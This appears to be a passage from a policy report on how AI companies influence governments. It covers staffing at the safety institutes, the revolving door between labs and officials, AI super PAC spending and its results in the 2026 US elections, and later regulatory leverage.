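Officials depend less on companies' explanations if they can test models themselves. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States also announced an institute in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Both look for dangerous abilities in models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but neither was set up with the power to stop a release.

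Several senior people at the British and American institutes came from the labs. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the American institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left in 2025 and joined Anthropic. Few other employers teach people how frontier models work, so an institute that refused to hire from the labs would struggle to find staff.

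Keeping technical staff is difficult too. The British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is generous for a civil servant but far less than a frontier lab can offer. The appeal of public service or early access to several companies' models may make up for some of the difference.

That access is largely voluntary. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments should test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet let the British institute do so. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and the two institutes then tested models from both companies before release. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason to avoid embarrassing them, though no study appears to have measured whether this makes its reports milder.

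Senior officials also move to companies. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, to a new post advising on national security. *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Driscoll had left the Pentagon two months earlier and quotes an academic who is concerned about conflicts of interest. The hire shows that OpenAI wants defence work. Establishing whether Driscoll favoured the company while in office would require examining the Army's decisions before the move.

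Some of Wei's experts thought such moves were not yet a serious problem. Others pointed to Cédric O, a former French minister known as a critic of the technology industry, who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption that would have helped it. One expert expected such moves to become more common once AI laws were in force, because the people who write the first rules would know best how to interpret them.

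### The super PACs and the 2026 elections

Donations and gifts came up as an important channel of influence in only four of Wei's interviews. Super PACs are groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. By 2026, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress. The $79 million excludes spending on state elections, for which Meta set up its own super PAC.

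Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists contributions to it of $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna. Brockman later dropped a plan to give more. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic, a significant backer, announced a $20 million gift to it in February 2026. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

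| Contest | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | None reported | Annie Andrews |
| Florida 25th District | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,426 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz |
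| Montana 1st District | $590,428 for Aaron Flint | None reported | Sam Forstag |
| Nebraska, Senate | None reported | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts |

Bores had co-written New York's AI safety law, but Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), so the primary was less of a vote on regulation than it looked. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future and still lost. Leading the Future defeated Bores but did not get a representative who shared its views.

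The attack on Bores may have been meant as a warning to other legislators. An expert told Wei and colleagues that many officials had seen an earlier promise by Andreessen's firm to fund friendly candidates as a threat against any regulation. Spending can therefore work even when the candidate loses, if it persuades someone else not to sponsor a bill. No one has published a count of abandoned bills, and Lasher's campaign suggests that the warning did not deter everyone.

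This money had a drawback in South Carolina, where Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7. The super PACs seem to have noticed the problem before the vote, when *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that they were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. As of 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in the bank. It eventually spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats.

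Backing candidates in safe seats makes a super PAC look effective. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, the writer Molly White (2026) examined a cryptocurrency super PAC's claim that 92 per cent of the candidates it backed had won. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to candidates who lost. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted nine losses for crypto and AI groups together in the first 12 competitive races with a result.

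The same caution applies to the other side. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that Tomorrow Together, a group that backs candidates who favour regulation, won all six of its races. That record doesn't show that the group's support changed any result, because the races may have been easy to win.

The results are also poor evidence of what voters think about AI. Democrats won by a very wide margin nationally, and Republicans backed by either network mostly lost. In a poll cited by Hiscott and Hendrycks, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more said the same of the cost of living and government corruption. Sam Altman, whose colleague had helped fund Leading the Future, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

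### Leverage after the elections

The Pentagon gained legal power over its suppliers in 2026, at least until the full D.C. Circuit acts. Anthropic kept its prohibitions anyway and still sold shares to the public in November, so a lab with enough other customers can refuse the military and survive. A smaller company might not want to take that risk, as Anthropic argues in its petition, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. But nobody has yet shown that another company gave in for fear of the same treatment.

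The White House is also treating AI more as a security matter. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). Three weeks earlier Trump had called the risks of AI a hoax. Whether the task force gives officials any influence over the labs will depend on its staff, its legal powers and what it can make companies disclose.

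Congress may become harder for companies to resist. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks that AI did not decide most people's votes but that strong AI legislation is now much more likely. The day after the election, Democrats looked set to hold as many as 56 Senate and 261 House seats, short of the 67 and 290 needed to override a presidential veto. According to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", so companies that want a weaker bill will probably still have White House support.

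On 3 November, local voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Companies can move some projects to places with fewer restrictions, but a lab that is already short of chips will lose time looking for a new site.
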